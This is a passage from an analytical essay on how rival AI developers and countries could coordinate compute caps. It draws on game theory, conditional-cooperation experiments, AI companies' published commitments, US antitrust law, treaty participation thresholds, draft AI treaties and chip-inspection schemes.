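They can solve this by signing a contract at the same moment. We can check this by assuming that all three have capped themselves and removing anyone whose condition fails. A and B each need one capped rival and have two, and C needs two and has two, so nobody is removed and the contract can bind all three. In practice, each could leave a signed promise with a neutral third party, who would put the promises into effect only when every condition was met.

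The sociologist Mark Granovetter described how fragile such sequences are in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his example, one person in a crowd of 100 will riot unprompted, a second will riot if one other person does, a third if two others do, and so on up to a person who needs 99 others, so everyone riots. If the second person needs two others instead of one, only the first person riots, although the crowd is almost identical. Similarly, a survey that found most AI developers willing to accept a cap would be weak evidence of whether they would ever adopt one.

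One entity dropping its cap can also lead another to drop its own. If C drops its cap, A and B keep theirs. If B drops its cap, C no longer has two capped rivals and drops its cap too, so only A, whose cap is unconditional, remains capped.

A could reduce its risk by capping first for a limited time. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the second section, a side gets 4.75 if both cap, 3.5 if both race, 1.6 if it caps alone and 8 if it races alone. A permanent cap is worthwhile for A only if there is at least a 60% chance that B will follow, and B has little reason to follow when it can get 8 by racing. If A will instead withdraw its cap after a tenth of the race unless B has followed, it risks only a tenth of the loss and needs only a 13% chance. B also has a reason to follow, because racing would bring it 8 for a tenth of the race and 3.5 for the rest, an average of 3.95, which is less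 than the 4.75 it gets if both cap. Neither side can be sure that the other won't cheat later, but A risks much less in finding out whether B is interested.

### Small steps and tit-for-tat

During the nuclear arms race, the psychologist Charles Osgood developed a strategy for acting first. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side announces a series of small concessions and carries them out on schedule. It invites the other side to reciprocate, but takes the first few steps whether or not the other side does. Each step should be easy to verify and too small to leave the first side defenceless. If the other side reciprocates, the steps get bigger. If the other side takes advantage, the first side retaliates just enough to restore the balance and leaves the offer open.

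An AI company would lose very little by taking the first steps of such a scheme. If it gave up 5% of its training compute for three months and nobody responded, it would lose four or five days' worth of training. If it gave up half, it would lose about six weeks' worth, roughly as long as Anthropic's delay in November 2026.

The record from nuclear testing is mixed. On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Eight weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. But the three countries had been negotiating for years, and a test in the atmosphere is hard to hide. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests, and he extended the moratorium several times. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February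 1987.

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, studied reciprocity with computer tournaments, which he described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). The programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators got 3 points each and two defectors got 1 each. If only one program defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. In the first tournament, fourteen entries and a program that moved at random played games of 200 rounds. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It averaged about 504 points a game, compared with the 600 that two constant cooperators would each get. After publishing the results, Axelrod ran a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit-for-tat won again.

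Tit-for-tat cooperates first, as A does in the original sequence. Two programs that copied each other but began by defecting would defect forever. Tit-for-tat also needs the game to last long enough. With Axelrod's payoffs, cheating on a tit-for-tat player gains nothing if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds, which means an average of at least three rounds. If AI developers need six months to notice a broken cap and respond, a round lasts six months, so they would have to expect the race to last at least another 18 months.

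Even then, copying may be too mild a punishment. With the payoffs used above, two sides that took turns racing would average 4.8 each, slightly more than the 4.75 each gets when both cap. A side facing tit-for-tat could therefore gain by racing in every other round. Two rounds of retaliation for each violation would remove that gain.

Mistakes are another problem. If A wrongly concludes that B has broken its cap, A races for a round, B copies it in the next, and they keep taking turns punishing each other. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod found that it helps to let some apparent violations go unpunished. That is reasonable advice for rivals who can only estimate each other's compute, but too much forgiveness makes it safe to cheat.

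### Experiments with conditional contributions

People often cooperate if others do. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), the economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Students could keep each token or put it into a common pool, which gave every member of the group, including the giver, 0.4 tokens. If everyone gave everything, each would end up with 32 tokens, but a student earned more by giving nothing, whatever the others did.

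Each student first chose an unconditional contribution and then filled in a table with what they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three. The experimenters randomly picked one member of each group and used that person's table and the others' unconditional choices, so both answers could affect real earnings. Half the students gave more when others gave more. About 30% gave nothing regardless of what others gave, and 14% gave more as others' contributions rose to a certain point, then gave less.

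Even the students who matched others tended to give a little less than the others did. Small shortfalls like this compound. If each of two developers cuts its compute by only 80% as much as the other last did, an initial cut of 20% shrinks to under 7% after five exchanges. Matching therefore works better when the parties fix the rate in advance.

Andreas Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler (2018) tested a formal mechanism for conditional commitments in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision in Dynamic Settings*. Each person offers to contribute if at least a certain number of people contribute in total, and the mechanism then carries out all the compatible offers together. In their laboratory experiment, groups using the mechanism contributed more than groups whose members simply chose whether to contribute.

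The four-person game shows why the required number of contributors matters. If each of the four students offers 20 tokens on condition that everyone contributes, a student who refuses cancels the deal and ends up with 20 instead of 32. If three of them would settle for three contributors, the fourth can refuse and collect 44, while the others get 24. That is still more than the 20 they would get with no deal, so the fourth can be fairly confident that they will go ahead. They could respond by insisting on four contributors next time.

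Students playing for small sums are a poor guide to how AI companies behave. The students' conditional offers were also credible because they knew the tables they filled in would be enforced, and companies have no such assurance.

### What AI companies have promised

OpenAI, Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, have all made restraint depend on rivals in some way, but none of their statements sets a compute cap.

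| Source | Condition | Response | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | A safety-conscious project is close to AGI | Stop competing and help it | Restraint |
| OpenAI's safety framework | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own requirements | Relaxation |
| Anthropic's policy, first commitment | No rival will soon have a comparable model | Delay until the risk is under control | Restraint, until Anthropic loses its lead |
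| Anthropic's policy, second commitment | All relevant rivals have the risk under control | Match them, delaying if necessary | Restraint |
| Anthropic's policy, third commitment | A rival has a better safeguard at a similar cost | Try to match it | Restraint, but not necessarily a delay |
| Hassabis | Other companies and countries join a pause | Support the pause | Restraint |

OpenAI made the oldest of these promises in its 2018 charter, which says it will stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The rival only has to be ahead and careful, in OpenAI's judgment, and doesn't have to restrain itself. The promise sets no deadline or penalty and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. In April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported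 that OpenAI would no longer step aside, citing a new statement of principles that left the promise out, but the promise was still on OpenAI's website in June.

The other OpenAI clause points the opposite way. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. OpenAI has since described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

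The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on one model do little good if criminals can use an equally capable model without them. But the least careful developer could end up setting the standard. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 90% of attempted misuse and a rival's block 50%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they block only 60% and still be more protective than the rival. A third developer with the same rule could do the same, and the careless rival would have no reason to improve.

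Anthropic moved from a largely unilateral promise to a conditional one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic (2026) replaced these rules on 24 February 2026. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

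The newer version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), gives the same reason at greater length. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

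Anthropic's first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to speed it up further. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors do have such models, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make the same argument about their own risks, it will delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall efforts to reduce risk.

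Neither commitment requires Anthropic to delay if a careless rival is close behind, because Anthropic is then neither clearly in the lead nor surrounded by careful competitors. This is the case that worries people most. The second condition is also hard to meet because all relevant competitors must satisfy Anthropic. If there were five, each with an independent 80% chance of doing so, all five would do so only about a third of the time.

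Anthropic says it would strongly consider holding back in other cases too, as it did in November 2026. Amodei has written that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a condition that depends on the technology rather than on its rivals.

The older policies also had conditions of that kind, called if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections or delay. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on LessWrong, disagreed about whether this implied that a company would pause alone. One thought it would be odd to read in an unwritten exception for when other developers weren't delaying. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, took the stronger view that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions.

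The new promises are less credible because of that history and because they are easy to change. Anthropic's board can approve a new version after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic need not publish it before the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Most of the later changes were minor, but Anthropic could withdraw the second commitment without notice after a rival had slowed down because it trusted that commitment. Doing so would mainly harm Anthropic's reputation.

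Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it. This is the clearest conditional commitment of the group, but he made it in conversation and it doesn't bind Google. The condition would also be very hard to meet, since one large country or company could prevent the pause by staying out. Semafor reported that Hassabis and Amodei had both suggested that, without regulators, no company could slow down alone.

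If the heads of all the leading companies will slow down only when the others do, they are all waiting for one another, as A, B and C were. A contract that they all signed at the same moment would end the wait, but it might be illegal in the United States.

### When coordination breaks antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it does not stop a company from deciding by itself to produce less or develop its products more slowly. Courts usually condemn a "naked" restraint, such as a bare agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output, without asking whether it did any good. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it. Courts would probably judge a joint testing standard by the rule of reason. A shared compute cap is closer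 to an output limit, because its purpose is to make every member develop AI more slowly than competition would.

Good intentions may not protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was undesirable. Regulators also have reason to be wary of agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control devices, and they settled.

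Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged AI slowdown. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, filed on 18 September 2026, they seek an injunction and treble damages (three times their losses). Huamani (2026) explained in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they argue a coordinated slowdown makes their AI subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to each company slowing down by itself.

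*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses, and treats Amodei's September essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew the risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

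A general expression of support may not be an agreement, and the companies could argue that they only endorsed safety work. Naming the rivals, stating the limit and adding a penalty all make a conditional commitment more credible, but they also make it easier to prove an agreement. A deposit might not work, since courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is probably safer, because Anthropic can observe what they do and respond without negotiating with them.

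Companies and lawyers have suggested several kinds of protection. Amodei proposes a narrow version, in which the government would mediate the companies' safety discussions or at least permit them. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. As the headline indicates, the administration thinks the companies want to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation, though Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, noted that this was his personal opinion.

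Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought regulators should not weigh safety against competition at all, because they lack the expertise and would soon face requests to weigh other social goals too. Several suggested that companies submit their plans to the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge them, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Neither would stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing.

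In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. His argument is more plausible for shared research than for a shared cap. For example, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages to actual losses for joint research ventures that register with the government, but it does not cover agreements that restrict the members' other research.

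A law that capped every developer's compute would avoid the problem, because companies that obey it are not making an agreement with one another. Antitrust law also generally allows competitors to lobby together for one, so the leading developers could jointly ask Congress for a cap that they could not safely agree on among themselves.

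## Caps that take effect once enough actors join

A participation threshold lets companies or countries sign a cap agreement one by one, because the agreement binds nobody until enough of them have joined. Rivals who are all waiting for one another could instead sign simultaneously, but dozens of them are unlikely to be ready at once.

Treaties that take effect only once enough countries join usually require a minimum number of ratifications, in which countries formally accept a treaty they have signed. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports that almost all international environmental treaties have such a requirement, and that little is known about how well it works.

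### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract is a promise that binds only if enough others make it. On crowdfunding sites, for example, backers pledge money to a project and pay only if the pledges reach a target, so nobody pays for a project that fails for lack of support.

For two rivals, a threshold of two works well. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, if A signs and B doesn't, the cap binds neither of them and A gets 3.5, instead of the 1.6 it would get by capping alone. If B signs, A gets 4.75 by signing and 3.5 by refusing. Signing is therefore never worse for A than refusing, although A could still gain by cheating once the cap took effect.

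When there are more actors and the cap takes effect before all of them have joined, some can stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Robyn Dawes and colleagues, 1986) reports experiments that separated this temptation from the fear of acting alone. Seven strangers were given $5 each and promised $10 each if enough of them gave up their $5. Those who kept their $5 got the $10 as well, for a total of $15. In one variation, contributors got their money back if too few people gave. In another there was no refund, but if enough people gave, those who had kept their money ended up with the same $10 as everyone else. The refund raised contributions only slightly, while removing the gain from keeping the $5 raised them to nearly 90%.

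Like the refund, a participation threshold removes the fear of acting alone but not the temptation to stay out. A national law can remove both for a country's developers because it also binds those that didn't want it.

The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a stronger version in 1998, the dominant assurance contract, in which the organizer pays those who signed if the threshold isn't met. For example, a foundation could promise every early signer $50 million if a cap had not taken effect within a year. This probably wouldn't work for AI developers. The largest would lose far more than $50 million under a cap, and a developer that expected too few others to join could sign just for the money.

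### Why large coalitions come apart

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) modelled treaties that no outside authority can enforce and concluded that they can achieve little. In his main model, members choose what is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. A treaty is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

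FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, has published a worked example with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each unit of pollution cut by any country is worth 10 to every country, but a country's costs rise with the square of its own cuts. A country acting alone cuts 40 units. Countries that join an agreement also count the benefit to other members, so each cuts 40 units times the number of members.

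| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

If all ten join, each gets 20,000, but a member that leaves alone gets 32,600. In a coalition of four, a member gets 5,600 and could get 6,200 by leaving. In a coalition of three, a member gets 4,600 whether it stays or leaves, so the treaty settles at three members and achieves only 12% of the possible gain.

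When a country leaves, each remaining member cuts 40 units less, but in a large coalition this penalty is too small to deter leaving. A country that leaves a coalition of ten loses 7,200 in benefits and saves 19,800 in costs. In general, leaving a coalition of k members saves (k + 1)/4 times as much as it loses, so leaving is worthwhile whenever there are more than three members. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a stable coalition can include anywhere from none to all of the countries. But when there are many countries, most of them join only if the treaty achieves little more than they would have achieved without it.

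A participation threshold changes what a country gets by staying out. If the treaty needs all ten countries, one that refuses to join gets 3,800 instead of 20,000. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, modelled countries that choose the threshold themselves, and found that it can hold together a coalition of some but not all of them. In an earlier version (2003), they say this explains why countries often agree on a threshold even when some of them do not intend to sign. In FAO's example, an outsider gets 6,200 without a threshold and 32,600 if a threshold of nine holds the other nine together. A government that argues for a high threshold may therefore be planning to stay out.

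The weakness is that the other countries may go ahead when one refuses. Nine members get 16,600 each if they go ahead and 3,800 if they don't, so they have a strong reason to lower the threshold to nine. The next country to refuse can then expect them to lower it to eight. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett points out that countries often renegotiate treaties. He argues that when they can, full cooperation among three or more countries may be impossible to sustain.

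Leakage could make the threat to abandon a compute cap more believable. If a missing member would buy the chips the others gave up, the others would have little reason to go ahead without it. The small number of frontier developers and leading countries also helps, since both countries join in Barrett's model when there are only two. But outsiders in his model only save money while others do the work. A developer outside a cap could also overtake the members, so it has more reason to stay out and is more of a concern to them.

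### Counting members or compute

Suppose five developers, A to E, hold 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the compute.

| Threshold | Who can block it alone | Most compute it can leave outside |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the five | Nobody | 55% |
| Four of the five | Nobody | 30% |
| At least 75% of compute | A | 25% |
| At least 80% of compute | A and B | 20% |
| At least 90% of compute | A, B, C and D | 10% |
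| All five | Everyone | None |

With a threshold of T% of compute, any developer that holds more than (100 − T)% has a veto. If the 75% rule required more than 75% instead of at least 75%, B would also have a veto, because the other four hold exactly 75%.

The four-of-five rule can take effect without A, the largest actor. Say the five actors have 100 units in total and the agreement caps each member at 15. B gives up 10 units, C gives up 5, and D and E give up nothing because they are already within the cap. If A buys the 15 units that B and C give up, it has 45, at least three times as much as any member.

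The 75% rule prevents this by requiring A to join, but A can then ask for a looser cap in return. If the cap rises to 25 units, A gives up 5 and nobody else gives up any. Barrett describes this as a choice between a "narrow but deep" treaty and a "broad but shallow" one. Here the narrow agreement frees 15 units and the broad one frees 5, so the broad one restrains more compute only if more than two-thirds of those 15 units would leak to A.

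A high threshold doesn't prevent leakage by itself. If A, B, C and D join with 90% of the compute, they free 30 units between them. E, the smallest developer, could buy all 30 and go from 10 units to 40, becoming the largest. The threshold needs to come with a rule about who may buy the freed chips.

### Four precedents

| Agreement | Threshold | Opened | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 11 ratifications covering two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals | September 1987 | January 1989 |
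| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | Adopted December 1997 | February 2005 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force |
| US National Popular Vote compact | States with 270 of the 538 electoral votes | First state joined in 2007 | Not in force |

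The Montreal Protocol met its threshold in under 16 months, and every UN member state eventually joined, probably more because of the treaty's trade restrictions than its threshold. The treaty banned trade between members and non-members in the chemicals it controlled and in products containing them. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that the market open to outsiders shrank with each new member, until the remaining countries had almost no choice but to join.

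Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, adds that rich countries paid poorer ones for the cost of complying, and that the companies making the old chemicals were well placed to sell the replacements. The threat to cut off trade, which members never had to carry out, was believable because they wanted to stop production from moving to non-members. Such leakage usually weakens an agreement, but here it gave members a reason to act on the threat.

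The Kyoto Protocol shows how holdouts gain power. The United States produced about 36% of the industrialised countries' emissions in 1990. After it rejected the treaty in 2001, the remaining countries had 64%, so any group with more than 9% could stop the treaty from taking effect by keeping the total below the required 55%. Russia could do this alone with 17%, as could Japan and Canada together with about 12%. According to Barrett, Japan and Canada insisted on generous credit for the carbon their forests absorbed before they would ratify. Russia already had a surplus of emission allowances that it could sell. It ratified in November 2004, six months after the European Union agreed to support its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

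The 55-party requirement was much easier to meet because developing countries counted towards it without having to cut their emissions. A threshold for compute caps that counted members could have the same flaw, since D and E can help to meet it without giving up any chips. Barrett concludes that making Kyoto's limits conditional on wide participation had little effect on what countries did. In 2005, the year the treaty took effect, Canada's emissions were 30% above its target.

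The test ban treaty gives a veto to each of the 44 states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors. Even if each had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify is only about 10%. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, China has signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. The treaty may still have had some effect, since only North Korea announced a nuclear test between 1999 and 2024.

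States in the National Popular Vote compact promise to give their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the most votes nationally. The compact takes effect once its members have 270 electoral votes, and by the end of 2024 they had 209. Unlike a compute cap, the compact doesn't need a higher threshold to prevent leakage, because 270 votes decide the election whatever the other states do.

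An agreement that takes effect after a set number of ratifications, regardless of which states ratify, can also miss its main targets. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed 50 ratifications and took effect in January 2021 without any nuclear-armed state. The 1946 whaling convention set both a minimum number and required members. It needed six ratifications, including those of the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, and took effect in 1948.

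### The AI drafts

Two draft AI treaties show how little attention thresholds have received. Both mainly limit training runs, and one also limits unmonitored chips, but neither limits the total compute a company or country may hold.

The first, a treaty written by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would set what they call a global compute cap. It would ban civilian and military AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and require safeguards for those above 10²¹ FLOP. It would enter into force 60 days after any two countries had ratified it, and for each later member 30 days after that country ratified.

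A threshold of two is enough if the two are the United States and China. But if the United States ratified first, expecting China to follow, and Luxembourg ratified next, the treaty would bind the United States but not China. The United States could avoid this by waiting to ratify on the same day as China, but then the threshold would not be protecting it. The draft also places no trade restrictions on non-members, so developers could respond by moving to one. Members could leave with six months' notice.

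Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a much stricter agreement in November 2025. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, because better methods would otherwise let developers do more with the same compute.

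Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility under international monitoring. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored group would be of little use for banned training. At full speed, the chips OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about ten minutes. The monitoring rule is the part of the draft most like a per-entity cap, but it applies to each cluster, not each owner. Companies would keep their chips and could have any number in monitored facilities.

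The draft sets several deadlines that start when the agreement enters into force, but its final articles, on revision, withdrawal and duration, do not specify how many ratifications that requires. In practice, the agreement needs the United States and China. Scher and colleagues say that no agreement would be viable without both. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. Scher and colleagues leave the council's other members to be negotiated. Other countries could join the agreement without getting a veto.

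They also describe how the agreement could come about in stages, though they present this as a hypothetical path and not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure communications, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems each year, and notify each other before major training runs.
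3. They negotiate limits, test ways to verify them, and bring in other countries.
4. The full agreement takes effect.

In two later stages, members work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then develop it safely. The first two stages would test each side's willingness without requiring either country to give up any compute, but both sides could keep building during these stages.

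Authorities would also bring chips under monitoring in stages, starting with clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, then reaching those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest would take up to two years. This schedule conflicts with the text of the agreement, which gives members 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit.

To get countries to join, Scher and colleagues rely more on how members treat non-members than on a threshold. Members could generally trade AI chips with one another but would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone else. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, unless members banned that too. A country that tried to build superintelligence could face sanctions and, as a last resort, military action. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a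 year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before leaving.

Denying AI chips to countries that haven't signed the treaty would resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. Such a ban should be easier to apply to AI chips than to most goods because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. But China is developing its own supply, and Barrett warns that trade restrictions can provoke retaliation if other countries consider the agreement unfair. A country with no frontier developer could reasonably object to losing access to chips for not signing a treaty that two larger countries control.

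Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but without global enforcement, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They think a pause may need to last decades, which would require more countries to join. They expect the United States and China together to have enough influence to bring in nearly all the others. That seems plausible while chip production is so concentrated, but less so if more countries learn to make the chips.

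### A threshold for per-entity caps

Anyone setting a threshold for per-entity caps would first have to decide who signs. If companies sign, they risk breaking antitrust law. If the threshold counted members, a company could also cheat by splitting in two and signing twice. A threshold based on compute would avoid that problem, but somebody would have to measure the compute.

Five American laboratories have nearly the same shares as A to E. By the Epoch AI estimates quoted earlier, OpenAI had 28% of the compute the five used at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16% and SpaceXAI 10%. A 75% rule would give both OpenAI and Google DeepMind a veto. But if Meta's compute was at the top of its plausible range, Google DeepMind's share would be 23.5%, too small for a veto. The developers would therefore need an audit of their compute before they could agree on who had to join.

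The threshold would also have to be a share of the developers' own compute, not the world's. All five together used less than 40% of the world's AI compute, so they could not reach a worldwide threshold of 75% by themselves.

Among countries, a threshold based on compute could be met without China, the country that matters most to the United States. By the count cited earlier, China has about 5.5% of the world's frontier AI chips, so other countries could reach a 75% threshold without it. Only a threshold above 94.5% would give China a veto, and it would also give one to every other country with as many chips. It would be simpler to require the United States and China by name, as the whaling convention did with certain countries, and add a compute threshold for everyone else.

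The countries that supply the chips may matter as much as those that use them, since they can stop outsiders from buying the chips that members give up. Taiwan is the most important supplier, but its diplomatic status makes it hard to include in a count of ratifications. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections. Taiwan already does this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although it is no longer counted as a member.

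Both Montreal and Kyoto measured shares in a fixed year, which stopped countries from changing their weight while others were deciding whether to ratify. AI compute grows too fast for a base year to stay useful for long. OpenAI's compute has been roughly quadrupling each year, and at that rate it would grow sixfold in the time the Montreal Protocol took to enter into force. A cap set as a fixed number of chips could therefore be easy to accept when a company signed but very severe by the time it took effect. Setting the cap as a multiple of each developer's compute on the starting date would avoid this, but developers could then raise their caps by buying more chips while waiting. A short deadline for signing would reduce both problems.

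The threshold could apply once or continuously. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty normally stays in force even if its membership later falls below the number required for it to take effect. The National Popular Vote compact, by contrast, applies only in election years when its members hold a majority of electoral votes on 20 July.

The second approach may suit compute caps better. Suppose A, B, C and D freeze their compute at a total of 90 units while E, outside the agreement, doubles its 10 units every year. The members' share falls from 90% to 82% after one year and 69% after two. If the cap lapses whenever their share drops below 75%, they don't have to stay frozen while E overtakes them. E would also have a reason to stop at 30 units, because any further growth would release its four rivals from the cap.

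## Checking compliance and responding to violations

A cap that lapses when an outsider grows too large, as in the last example, only protects its members if they can tell how large the outsider is. Every reciprocal cap has the same weakness. A party will keep to its limit only if it expects to learn of cheating early enough to do something about it:

time to detect + time to respond < time the cheater needs

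Arms-control specialists use "breakout time" to mean the time a cheater needs to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose a country hides 200,000 H100s and would gain that advantage by performing 10²⁷ operations on them. At 40% of full speed, that takes 145 days. Its rival inspects every 30 days, has a 50% chance of finding the chips each time, and needs 30 days to respond. The rival therefore has 115 days, enough for three inspections, to find the chips and still respond in time.

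| Hidden chips | Breakout time | Time left to detect them | Inspections | Chance of detection in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 145 days | 115 days | 3 | 88% |
| 400,000 | 72 days | 42 days | 1 | 50% |
| 200,000, a year later | 48 days | 18 days | 0 | 0% |

The last row again assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. An inspection schedule that works when the parties sign could therefore be useless a year later.

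A cap on chip holdings gives more warning than a limit on training runs because a country breaks the cap when it acquires the chips, before it trains anything. If the cheater needs four months to build a data centre that inspectors could spot under construction, the chance in the last row rises from zero to 94%. Hidden chips also matter less under a cap than under a ban. If each side may legally use 1 million H100s, another 200,000 add a fifth to the cheater's compute, whereas under a ban on training large models, those 200,000 could support the only large project in the world.

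### What inspectors would have to count

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI limits training runs and unmonitored clusters, so its inspectors need to know where chips are and what they are running. Inspectors checking a per-entity cap would also need to know who controls the chips.

Chips that a company owns are the easiest to count. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making them. Each country would submit a register of its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. Countries would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.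 An authority that enforced a per-company cap could add each owner's name to this register.

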